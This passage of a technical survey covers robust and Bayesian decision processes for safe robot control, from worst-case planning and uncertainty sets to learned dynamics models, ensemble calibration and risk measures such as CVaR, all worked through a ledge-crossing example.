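The best policy for this larger process optimally balances collecting information and using it, on average over μ. An action that looks poor in the short term may be worth taking if it changes the belief in a way that improves later decisions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the belief an "information state" and see this principled treatment of exploration as a major advantage of Bayesian methods. They warn, however, that planning over beliefs usually takes much more computation than planning over ordinary states.

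For the ledge, the belief depends only on the numbers of crossings and falls. A job of up to 100 crossings has 5,151 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all. In most tasks, the belief depends on which next state followed each state and action. With ten states and four actions, each step can turn out in 40 ways, so there are about 10¹⁶ possible histories after ten steps. Many histories lead to the same belief, but the number of different beliefs still grows quickly.

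The problem can be hard even when the list of candidates is short. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reports that it is NP-hard to find the policy with the best average return across just two equally plausible decision processes with different dynamics. This means that an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time, with running time growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, could be used to solve a large class of famously difficult problems, also in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Particular cases can still be easy, as the ledge is, and approximate methods may do well on others.

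### Planning for the worst model

A designer who drops the plausibilities and plans for the worst candidate is solving a robust Markov decision process. The set of candidates, U, is its uncertainty set. Written in terms of cost, the problem is a search for the policy π that achieves

min over π of max over p in U of E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ].

We can picture this as a game in which the agent picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the model under which that policy performs worst.

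In the standard version, the opponent picks one model and has to keep it, so an agent with memory may be able to work out which model it is. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, A and B. Under one model, A leads to a state worth one unit of reward and B leads to a state worth nothing. Under the other model, the two outcomes are swapped. From either state, the agent returns to the start and chooses again.

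An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every step, which takes it to the good state half the time. An agent with memory needs to toss the coin only once, because it sees where its action leads and chooses correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it.

If the opponent can change the model at every visit, earlier observations don't help, and the best policy is again to toss a coin every time. Learning also doesn't help under a fixed model if the uncertainty set includes every mixture of the two models, because under the half-and-half mixture both actions lead to the good state half the time.

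### What rectangularity makes possible

Planners usually solve decision problems by dynamic programming, which calculates the values of later states first and uses them to choose actions in earlier ones. This works only if the planner can deal with one state at a time.

A planner that works backwards can overestimate the risk when the same fixed unknown affects several states. Suppose a robot has to cross two ledges in a steady wind, which may blow left or right. The first ledge has its drop on the left and the second on the right. The robot has a 10 per cent chance of falling if the wind blows towards the drop, and otherwise it does not fall. Each wind direction is dangerous on only one ledge, so the worst-case chance of a fall is 10 per cent. But the planner assumes the worst wind for the second ledge and then the opposite wind for the first, which gives 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent, a risk that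 no steady wind could produce.

Rectangularity is the assumption that rules out such links between states. A set of models is rectangular if the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, without affecting its options anywhere else. The name comes from geometry. In a rectangle, any permitted x can go with any permitted y, whereas in a circle the choice of x limits the choice of y. With a separate set U(s, a) for each state and action, the lowest worst-case cost V satisfies

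V(s) = min over a of max over p in U(s, a) of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

The planner can start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A weaker form of rectangularity requires independence only between states, so one unknown may affect several actions in the same state. The best policy may then need to choose actions at random.

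Grand-Clément shows that the weaker form's version of the equation gives the correct worst case for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set is rectangular by state after all mixtures of its members are added. For other sets, even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard.

Rectangular problems are much easier, though not trivial. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies sets described by linear inequalities, the usual form in practice. If the sets for different states and actions are independent, a computer can calculate a policy's worst-case value in polynomial time. If the discount factor is also held constant, it can find the best policy in polynomial time.

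### Why the worst can happen at every step

In the wind example, the rectangular version of the problem lets the wind change direction between the ledges. Rectangularity has this effect in general. Grand-Clément considers an opponent that can choose a new model from U at every step, after seeing the current state. A second opponent must keep one model, but can choose it from the smallest set that contains U and is rectangular by state. The worst that either opponent can do to a policy without memory is the same. So a designer who adds rectangularity for convenience also gives up the assumption that one of the original models holds throughout.

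If a set is already rectangular for each state and action, letting the opponent change its choice at each step makes no difference. Iyengar proved this in 2005, according to a 2024 survey also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The result applies only to the worst case. When the model is drawn at random from μ, the figures of 19 and 63 per cent still differ.

Rectangularity can make a planner too cautious. Suppose a planner knows only that each of 100 ledges is either good or bad. In the worst case, all of them are bad and the robot can expect 9.1 falls. But if each ledge independently has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, the probability that all 100 are bad is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A robot that plans for the worst case may refuse a job that is almost certainly acceptable.

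### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed a less extreme goal that makes use of the plausibilities. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, write it as a search for the policy π and the largest number y such that

P[ ρ(π, p) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ, where p is drawn from μ.

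Here ρ(π, p) is the policy's expected return under model p. The criterion requires this return to be at least y under all but a fraction δ of the plausible models. Setting δ to 0 gives the worst case, and setting it to 0.5 gives the median. The criterion protects only against uncertainty about which model is correct. It averages over the randomness within each model, so a policy can meet it and still have some very bad episodes.

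In the ledge example, the corresponding criterion bounds the expected number of falls in 100 crossings with confidence 1 − δ. If the ledge is fixed, the bound is 9.1 at δ = 0.05, because the bad ledge is too probable to exclude. At δ = 0.10, the bound drops to 0.1, because the criterion excludes the bad ledge completely, however dangerous it is. If the ledge is redrawn at each crossing, good and bad ledges largely balance out. At δ = 0.05, we can be 95% confident that at most 15 of the 100 ledges are bad, which gives at most 1.45 expected falls.

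Delage and Mannor proved that optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, so Behzadian and colleagues approximate it with a robust decision process. They construct an uncertainty set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, then find the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. The policy's true expected return is therefore no lower than this worst case with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that μ is sound.

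This guarantee may be much lower than the best possible one. A rectangular set makes the problem tractable, but it includes combinations of bad transitions that are very implausible under μ. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the loss depends on how much the expected value of the next state can vary within the set. The set therefore only needs to be narrow in directions that substantially affect the return.

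In one example, an action leads to one of three outcomes, two worth 0.25 and one worth −1. The standard set treats errors in all three probabilities alike and guarantees a return of −0.06 with 80 per cent confidence. Reshaping the set to limit errors in the probability of the bad outcome, while keeping it about the same size, raises the guaranteed return to 0.16 with the same confidence.

### Two fixed models are already hard

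Li (2025) shows in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the problem with a fixed model is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set contains only two models. Despite the title, the problem is a robust decision process of the kind described above, in which an opponent chooses one transition model from the uncertainty set at the start. Li considers only policies that choose actions based on the current state and time, not on earlier steps.

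The proof for policies that do not randomise uses the partition problem, which is to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes one step of the decision problem, with a choice between two actions. One action costs that number under the first model and nothing under the second, and the other does the opposite. A policy therefore divides the numbers into two groups, and its worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums. This cost equals half the total only if the two sums are equal, so finding the best policy also solves the partition problem.

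A policy could get around this by randomising at every step. Li's second proof handles such policies by adding another choice to each step, so that randomising incurs an extra cost.

Li also shows that ordinary training, which improves a policy in small steps, can stop at the wrong policy. In a small example, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0, and every small change makes it worse, although a very different policy achieves −1. This does not happen with a single known model and randomised policies.

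The restriction to policies without memory matters because, in the number puzzle, an agent with memory would learn the true model from the outcome of its first action and could then avoid all further costs. But Grand-Clément reports that finding the best worst-case policy for two fixed models is NP-hard even when the policy can use its whole history.

Li traces the difficulty to the links a fixed model creates between states. If the opponent can choose a new model at every step, dynamic programming works again, and for suitable sets of models a computer can find the best policy efficiently. But if a robot's mass is unknown and constant, that policy guards against changes in mass that will never happen.

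### Limiting how often things go wrong

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes a compromise in which the dynamics can differ from the designer's best estimate in at most D states. Setting D to 0 means trusting the estimate completely, and setting it to the number of states gives the full rectangular worst case.

If deviations are independent and their probabilities are known, the designer can calculate a suitable D. For 100 ledges, each with a 10 per cent chance of being bad, Mannor and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 21 bad ledges at 99 per cent confidence. The worst case within this limit is about 2 expected falls, compared with 9.1 if every ledge could be bad.

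This calculation fails if the ledges share a cause of danger, such as ice, because many may then be bad at the same time. A designer can then model the shared causes directly. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) describes sets in which every transition probability is a mixture of a few underlying factors. The factors vary independently, but each can affect many states at once.

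Planning for a fixed model remains hard even when the number of deviations is limited. Mannor and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if the opponent must choose the deviating states in advance, although it becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. They can solve a version in which the opponent decides during the episode and the limit applies to the number of steps with a deviation. The planner adds the number of remaining deviations to the state and works backwards as usual.

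This requires the agent to notice each deviation after it happens. That is a reasonable assumption for a helicopter that flies into a storm, but less so for a robot on a slightly slippery floor.

The fixed version is even harder if the policy cannot randomise. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, point out that safety certification may require a system to behave the same way every time. Under this restriction, the problem is NP-hard even with two time steps and one uncertain reward, although an efficient algorithm can guarantee almost a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. If the transition probabilities can deviate for just two state-action pairs, even deciding whether any policy has a worst-case reward above zero is NP-hard.

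## How is a distribution over dynamics learned, and how is it carried forward in time?

The ledge example started with two candidate models and a plausibility for each. For a real robot, the designer must derive μ from a record of past crossings or from an engineer's simulator. Each way of deriving μ misses something different. Most of these methods also describe only a single step, whereas a safety limit usually covers many, so the designer needs a separate rule for carrying the uncertainty forward.

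### Counting transitions

If a system has only a few states, the agent can learn by counting. Suppose a robot attempting a crossing can get across, turn back or fall. Its beliefs about the three unknown probabilities are usually represented by a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number αᵢ for each outcome. These numbers work like counts of past observations, and the agent adds 1 to αᵢ each time outcome i occurs. If the counts add up to α₀, the mean model gives outcome i probability mᵢ = αᵢ/α₀. The variance of outcome i's probability under μ is mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(α₀ + 1).

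Suppose the designer starts with counts of 8, 1 and 1. The robot then gets across 85 times, turns back four times and falls once, which makes the counts 93, 5 and 2. The estimated probability of a fall is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.014. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the counts would be 858, 41 and 11, and the estimate would be 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.0036.

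By the law of total variance, the epistemic share of the variance for a single crossing is 1/(α₀ + 1), or about 1 per cent when the total count α₀ is 100. Over the next T crossings with the same fixed probabilities, the share is T/(α₀ + T). If a robot with a total count of 100 is about to make 100 more crossings, half of the variance in its number of falls therefore comes from not knowing the probabilities.

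*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) observes that virtually all existing model-based methods kept only a point estimate of the dynamics. It argues for a distribution because that shows how unsure the agent should be about which action is best. But when the event of interest is rare, the distribution can depend heavily on the starting counts, which are assigned to each outcome before any data are collected. For example, if a robot has crossed 100 times without falling, and the counts for falls and non-falls both started at 1, the estimated probability of a fall is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. If the counts started at 0.01 for falls and 0.99 for non-falls, the estimate from the same data is about 0.01 per cent.

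The standard scheme also keeps separate counts for every state and action, so the agent learns nothing about the next stretch of the ledge from a fall on this one. When positions and speeds are continuous, the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting no longer works.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. For dynamics, the input z is the state and action together, and the output is the next state or the change in state. The designer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is σ_f² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where σ_f² is the variance of the function's value at any input, d is the distance between the two inputs, and ℓ is a length scale. This kernel makes the outputs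 similar when d is small compared with ℓ, so an observation at one input also informs predictions at nearby inputs.

After some observations with outputs y, and with a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance of the function at z are

m(z) = k_zᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ y,

v(z) = k(z, z) − k_zᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k_z.

The vector k_z lists the covariances between z and each observed input, K holds the covariances among the observed inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ_w² is the noise variance. The epistemic variance is v(z) and the aleatoric variance is σ_w², so a prediction of the next state has variance v(z) + σ_w².

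The variance v(z) grows with distance from the data, as an example with a single observation shows. If σ_f² and ℓ are 1 and σ_w² is 0.1, then v = 1 − exp(−d²)/1.1 at distance d from the observed input. This is 0.09 at the input itself, 0.67 one length scale away and 0.98 at two. Repeating the observation 100 times lowers v to 0.001 at that input but only to 0.63 one length scale away, and the noise variance stays at 0.1 everywhere.

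The formula for v(z) does not include the outputs y, so a surprising observation moves the predicted mean but does not increase the variance unless the agent also refits the kernel. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) choose the values of σ_f, ℓ and σ_w that make the data most probable. Predictions then treat these values as known, so v(z) omits uncertainty about them. The kernel above also assumes smooth dynamics, so a robot with data from both sides of a kerb may confidently predict a gentle slope in between. Some safe exploration methods rely on error bounds for Gaussian processes that hold with high probability under further assumptions about the true function.

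### Ensembles of neural networks

Neural networks cope better with large datasets and abrupt contacts, but one network is only one model. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five. Each network got its own dataset, which they made by sampling the recorded transitions with replacement. Each network b predicts a mean m_b and a variance σ_b² for the next state s′, and training minimises the sum of

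(m_b − s′)²/σ_b² + log σ_b²

over the data. The first term penalises a network that makes large errors while predicting a small variance, and the second stops it from predicting a huge variance everywhere. Unlike the networks with latent variables described earlier, each of these assumes that the noise has a single peak.

The distribution μ gives each of the five networks a plausibility of one fifth. Suppose the networks predict mean distances of 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12 cm between the robot and the edge, each with a variance of 1 cm². The aleatoric part is the average predicted variance, 1 cm². The epistemic part is the variance of the five means, 0.8 cm².

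The accuracy of this split depends on how the model is trained. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values far from the training data. It can also be wrong near the data if the code uses the wrong loss. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found an example in the released code of a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. The code drew a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and minimised the squared distance between that sample and the true next state. For a predicted mean m, predicted standard deviation σ and true next state s′, the expected loss is (m − s′)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the robot is. On synthetic data with known noise, this loss made the predicted noise 22 times too small, while the loss used by Chua and colleagues recovered the right level. The developers had interpreted the small variance as a sign that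 the environment had little randomness.

Disagreement misses any error that all the networks share. One source of shared error is model inadequacy, the term used in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) for the error that remains in the best model of a given kind even after unlimited training. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) showed that a learned variance can detect some of the inadequacy that disagreement misses, because the training loss treats persistent errors as noise. This helps an agent decide where to distrust its model, but it also means that the "aleatoric" estimate includes model error as well as chance.

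### Distributions that a designer chooses

In domain randomisation, the designer chooses μ, a distribution over simulator settings. The program usually draws one set of values for each training episode and keeps the model fixed until the episode ends. The noise the simulator adds at each step is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of settings represents what the designer does not know.

Even a range that includes the real friction may give a dangerous condition little weight. If slippery floors take up 2 per cent of the friction range, the agent meets one in about one episode in 50. Because training optimises average performance, a policy that fails on every slippery floor can still do well. Widening the range can also make the agent overly cautious. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) call it tedious to find settings that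 make an agent robust enough for the real robot without too much caution. They add that a fast, accurate simulator can be impossible to build for tasks with a lot of contact.

They favour training an ensemble on the robot's own data and using its predicted noise as the randomisation. They report that a small, unstable one-wheeled robot trained this way outperformed a conventional controller at racing after 11 minutes of real-world data. Such data can correct a designer's wrong guess about friction, but only for floors the robot has driven on.

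### From one step to many

All these methods can predict one step ahead. To predict 100 steps ahead, a program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, and the designer must decide how to handle the uncertainty at each step. The simplest rule passes on only the average prediction and ignores the uncertainty. Chua and colleagues point out that small errors then compound quickly, and the prediction doesn't show how large the error has become.

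PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, passes on a Gaussian distribution over states. It starts with a Gaussian for the current state and uses the policy to form a joint Gaussian over state and action. It then puts this whole distribution through the Gaussian-process model. The output is generally not Gaussian, because the model bends different parts of the input differently. PILCO therefore calculates the output's mean and variance and replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same ones, a step known as moment matching. If Δ is the predicted change in the state x, the new mean and variance are

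mean(xₜ₊₁) = mean(xₜ) + mean(Δ),

var(xₜ₊₁) = var(xₜ) + var(Δ) + 2 cov(xₜ, Δ)

for a one-dimensional state. PILCO repeats this up to the horizon, adds up the expected costs, and adjusts the policy in the direction that lowers the total.

Deisenroth and colleagues say that PILCO treats model uncertainty as noise. It therefore assumes a redrawn model, in which an error about friction at one step is independent of the error at the next. PILCO also assumes that the distribution over states is Gaussian. If a robot will end up on either the left or the right of a pillar, moment matching can put the most probable position inside the pillar.

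Chua and colleagues avoid the Gaussian shape by simulating individual trajectories, 20 for each plan in their experiments. Each trajectory uses one of the five networks at a time and samples the next state from that network's prediction. One version, TS1, picks a network at random at every step, which treats the model as redrawn each time. The other, TS∞, keeps the same network throughout a trajectory, which treats the model as fixed. TS∞ also makes it possible to separate chance from ignorance over the whole horizon, in the same way as Depeweg and colleagues do.

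The choice can matter a great deal for safety. Suppose that a robot walks 100 steps along a ledge without correcting its course. Noise moves it sideways with a variance of 1 cm² per step. The candidate models also disagree about a steady sideways drift, which has a mean of zero and a variance between models of 0.25 cm² per step. If the drifts are Gaussian and the drop is 25 cm to one side, the rules give these results:

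| What the program carries forward | Assumption about the model | Standard deviation after 100 steps | Chance of ending past the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction only | The average is exact, with no noise | 0 cm | 0% |
| PILCO's moment matching | Errors are independent between steps | 11 cm | 1.3% |
| Trajectories, TS1 | A new model applies at every step | 11 cm | 1.3% |
| Trajectories, TS∞ | One unknown model applies throughout | 51 cm | 31% |

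If the robot has one unknown drift that never changes, 31 per cent is the right answer. Yet most recent methods redraw the network at every step, according to *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025). One reason may be that redrawing made little difference to reward when Chua and colleagues tested it. The choice of model mattered more, and ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on three of their four tasks. However, average reward is a poor measure of the risk of a rare fall, so these results are weak evidence for redrawing the network in a safety calculation.

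Frauenknecht and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that TS1 makes the system look more random than it is. In the example, the real robot's noise alone would give a standard deviation of 10 cm, and TS1 gives 11. The two criticisms are compatible because this one concerns how much the real robot's path varies between tries, while the earlier one concerns how far the robot may end up from the model's prediction.

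The paper's own method, Infoprop, is meant to answer the first question. It combines the networks' predictions into one estimate of the real dynamics, removes the networks' disagreement from the simulated path, and tracks that disagreement separately. If the noise has variance N and the disagreement has variance D, then given a simulated next state, the corresponding real state is uncertain with variance ND/(N + D). In the ledge example, this variance is 0.2 cm² at the first step. Infoprop adds up the entropy of this uncertainty along the path and stops the simulation when the entropy at one step or the total exceeds a limit.

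This assumes that, in the region where the agent uses the model, the networks have negligible bias and do not underestimate the noise. An ensemble trained with the faulty loss that Singh found would underestimate it. Because the simulated paths no longer include the disagreement between networks, only the stopping rule can account for epistemic uncertainty.

For Gaussian processes, the counterpart of TS∞ is to draw a whole function and keep it for the entire episode. Vignola and colleagues do this and require the policy to be safe under every function they draw. The simulation needs the function's values only at the states and actions it visits, so the program does not have to store values at infinitely many inputs, which would be impossible.

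### How errors grow with the horizon

Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) bound how far a model can overestimate a policy's return, and their bound shows why long predictions are hard. An error at one step affects every later state, so for each step the bound adds up the errors at all earlier steps. If the largest one-step error is constant and there is no discounting, the bound is about 78 times as large for a horizon of 100 steps as for one of 10. Actual errors can grow much more slowly, because a stable system corrects some of them.

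Training can also reduce the growth. A network normally learns to predict one step from a true state, but in a long simulation its input is its own earlier output. Singh compared this standard training with training on the network's own multi-step predictions, using ten recorded episodes of the four-legged robot and holding each one out in turn. Over 368 steps, standard training gave 5.9 times the error of multi-step training and was worse on all ten episodes. Standard training was slightly better for single-step predictions, at least on short stretches of data. A model chosen for its one-step accuracy can therefore be the wrong one for a long safety calculation.

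Other methods end a simulation early when the model seems unreliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the usual fixed cap on length and stops a simulation when the epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold taken from the training data. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model's errors are large.

### Does disagreement track the true error?

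An uncertainty estimate can rank errors correctly but get their size wrong. A correct ranking is mostly enough for a stopping rule, because the designer can tune the threshold. But the size must also be right to support a claim such as "the robot will stay within 10 cm of this path with 95 per cent probability".

Singh measured both on the released ensemble for the four-legged robot. Over 100-step predictions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. This is partly because both grow with time, but disagreement also ranked the errors better than a step counter did. However, disagreement greatly understated the size of the errors. If the errors were Gaussian and the estimates right, 68 per cent of errors would be within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6 per cent were.

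Part of the cause was how the released code carries predictions forward. It feeds the average of the five networks' predictions back to every network, so their predictions never drift apart. When Singh fed each network its own predictions instead, as in TS∞, coverage rose to 33 per cent. The networks also share 89 per cent of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. Even at one step, before any error has accumulated, coverage was only 16 per cent. These results come from one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

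Models that learn from camera images add a further difficulty because they predict compressed representations called latent states. *Biased Dreams* tested a widely used recurrent model from unfamiliar starting states in four simulated tasks. Disagreement between the predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing over 50 steps. The model's predictions had drifted towards states that were common in the training data, where the predictors agree. Those states also seemed to have high rewards, and the model overestimated the reward. For the same type of model, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that the predicted variance is not a calibrated measure of aleatoric uncertainty either.

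The drift towards familiar states may be specific to recurrent models. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble built on a fixed, pretrained image encoder, in a simulated task where an arm pushes a T-shaped block. Disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, as it should. But its rank correlation with the block's true position error fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth, and across a whole simulation a step counter ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, used a similar encoder and found that the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when they were random. A learning agent tries unusual actions, so the second result is more worrying for exploration.

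Vakalis also shows why error in the latent state can be a poor guide to safety. In three models of a simulated running robot, the predicted effect of an action on the latent state was broadly right, but the part of this prediction that determined the robot's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. Predicting no effect on speed would have been more accurate. Five models of another design did not fail this badly.

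### When the world changes

Disagreement can fall when the robot meets conditions it has never seen. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery partway through an episode, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal episodes went off in 2 per cent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13 per cent.

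The networks received three successive images, enough to show how the block was moving, but they made little use of the earlier two. When Khan and Šiljak replaced those two with copies of the current image, the predictions were about as accurate as before, even on the slippery floor. All the training data had the same friction, so the networks had no reason to learn how the block responds to a push. Increasing the number of networks from five to fifty would not make them disagree about this response, because none of them would represent it.

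Their ensemble had three members, each with only about 5 per cent of the original model's training, but the original model ignored the motion as well. They think training with varied friction would probably fix this case. That is domain randomisation again, and it has the same limit, because the next unfamiliar floor may differ in a property the designer did not vary.

Any method that uses ensemble disagreement to decide where to trust a model relies on the model being accurate where the ensemble agrees. For example, the safety filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* keeps the agent where its ensemble is confident, so it protects the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate there.

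### What recalibration can repair

If a model's uncertainty estimates rank its predictions correctly but are too large or too small, a correction factor may be enough. The designer compares past predictions with recorded outcomes to find the multiplier that makes the intervals contain the right share of outcomes, then applies it to later estimates. Singh reports that Malik and colleagues did this for a dynamics model in reinforcement learning in 2019.

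For the four-legged robot, the released ensemble's standard deviation needed to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 42 times as large over 368 steps, so Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the 68 per cent target at every horizon. At two standard deviations, coverage over 100 steps was 84 per cent instead of 95, because very large errors, on which a safety limit usually depends, were more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

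The released ensemble may have trained on some of these episodes. Singh trained other models without the test episodes, and their corrected coverage over 100 steps averaged 67 per cent. But only 72 of the 180 separate checks were close enough to the target, so errors above and below it were offsetting each other in the average.

Recalibration also assumes that future episodes resemble the recorded ones. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the ratio of error to disagreement rose about 3.6-fold, so a multiplier fitted on the normal floor would have been too small by that factor. The gap between each prediction and the image that arrived one step later did respond to the change, doubling in size. An agent can monitor that gap without an ensemble, but only after taking the step.

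## How does a risk operator turn many possible models into one safety number?

Suppose the robot's owner will accept two expected falls in 100 crossings of one ledge. The expected number is 0.1 if the ledge is good and 9.1 if it is bad, so the policy meets this budget under one model and far exceeds it under the other. A risk operator combines the two figures into one number that the owner can compare with the budget. In this example, both figures already average over luck within a model, leaving only the uncertainty about the ledge.

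### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. At 85 per cent confidence, it is the smallest t for which models with an expected cost of at most t have a total plausibility of at least 85 per cent. The good ledge alone has a plausibility of 90 per cent, so VaR is 0.1. The percentile criterion described earlier uses VaR, which is why the bad ledge can have no effect on it.

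Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst stated fraction of cases, written α. If α is 0.15, the bad ledge takes up 10 of the 15 percentage points and the good ledge the other 5, so CVaR is (0.10 × 9.1 + 0.05 × 0.1)/0.15 = 6.1. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, use an equivalent formula that turns the calculation into a minimisation:

CVaR(Z) = min over u of { u + E[max(Z − u, 0)]/α }.

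Here Z is the uncertain cost, and VaR is a value of u that achieves the minimum. For the ledge, u = 0.1 gives 0.1 + (0.1 × 9.0)/0.15 = 6.1 again. (Some papers label this measure by its confidence level, 0.85, instead of the fraction 0.15. All levels below are worst fractions.)

### What makes a risk measure coherent

A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms. For costs, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy costs at least as much as another under every model, its risk is at least as high.
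- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to the cost under every model adds the same amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Queeney and Benosman list convexity instead of subadditivity, which comes to the same thing when positive homogeneity holds.

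CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not, because it can break subadditivity. Suppose the owner adds a second job of 100 crossings on another ledge, which independently has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. Each job has a VaR of 0.1, so the separate figures add up to 0.2. But the chance that at least one ledge is bad is 19 per cent, more than the 15 per cent that VaR ignores, so the VaR of both jobs together is 9.2. An owner who checked the jobs one at a time would approve both and miss the danger. CVaR for the pair is 9.8, which is less than the 12.2 from adding the separate figures.

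A penalty on the standard deviation can break monotonicity. For one ledge, the standard deviation between models is 2.7 falls, so the mean plus four standard deviations is 11.8. A policy with 9.1 expected falls on either kind of ledge would score 9.1 and appear safer, although it is worse on a good ledge and no better on a bad one. Depeweg and colleagues' penalties, described earlier, also use standard deviations, so with a large enough weight they could favour a policy that is never better.

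### Distortion measures and the Wang transform

A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of the models' costs that adjusts each model's weight according to its rank. The designer sorts the models from highest to lowest cost and adds up their plausibilities in that order to get running totals u₁, u₂ and so on up to 1. A nondecreasing distortion function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, converts these totals into weights. The model in position k gets the weight g(uₖ) − g(uₖ₋₁), with u₀ = 0.

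Setting g(u) = u gives the ordinary mean. CVaR uses g(u) = min(u/α, 1), and the Wang transform uses

g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and η ≥ 0 sets the level of caution. A distortion measure is coherent exactly when g is concave, so that its slope never increases. VaR fails this test because its g stays at 0 and then jumps to 1.

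With two candidate models, the bad ledge comes first in the order and gets the weight g(0.1). The risk is then 0.1 + 9.0 × g(0.1).

| Operator | Weight on the bad ledge | Risk, in expected falls | Within a budget of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| VaR at 85% confidence | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 0.30 | 2.8 | No |
| CVaR, worst 15% of models | 0.67 | 6.1 | No |
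| Worst case | 1 | 9.1 | No |

An operator's setting matters as much as the choice of operator. The job fails under VaR at 95 per cent confidence, which is 9.1, but passes under CVaR over the worst half of the models, which is 1.9. If the costs are normally distributed, the Wang transform with η = 0.75 is a fairly mild form of caution, since it adds 0.75 standard deviations to the mean, about as much as CVaR over the worst 53 per cent.

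### Caution as distrust of the plausibilities

A coherent risk measure has a second interpretation, known as its dual form. Under standard technical conditions, it equals the worst expected cost over a set of permitted changes to μ:

ρ(Z) = max over permitted ξ of E_μ[ξZ].

The function ξ multiplies each model's plausibility. It can't be negative, and its average under μ must be 1 so that the new plausibilities still add up to 1. Each coherent risk measure has its own set of permitted choices of ξ. For CVaR, the only further condition is that ξ never exceeds 1/α.

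With α = 0.15, CVaR can multiply a model's plausibility by at most 6.67. The worst permitted change therefore raises the bad ledge's plausibility from 0.10 to 0.67 and lowers the good ledge's to 0.33, which gives 6.1 falls. If α were 0.10 or less, the bad ledge's plausibility could rise to 1, and CVaR would equal the worst case.

This helps the owner choose an operator when the 10 per cent figure is only a rough guess. The Wang result of 2.8 is an upper bound on the expected number of falls if the true chance of a bad ledge is at most 30 per cent. The CVaR result is an upper bound for any chance up to 67 per cent. The set of reweighted distributions is an ambiguity set, so a designer who uses a coherent risk measure is also planning for the worst distribution over models in that set.

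However, reweighting cannot introduce a model that μ leaves out. If the designer gives icy ledges a plausibility of zero, every permitted reweighting leaves it at zero, so even the worst-case operator excludes ice.

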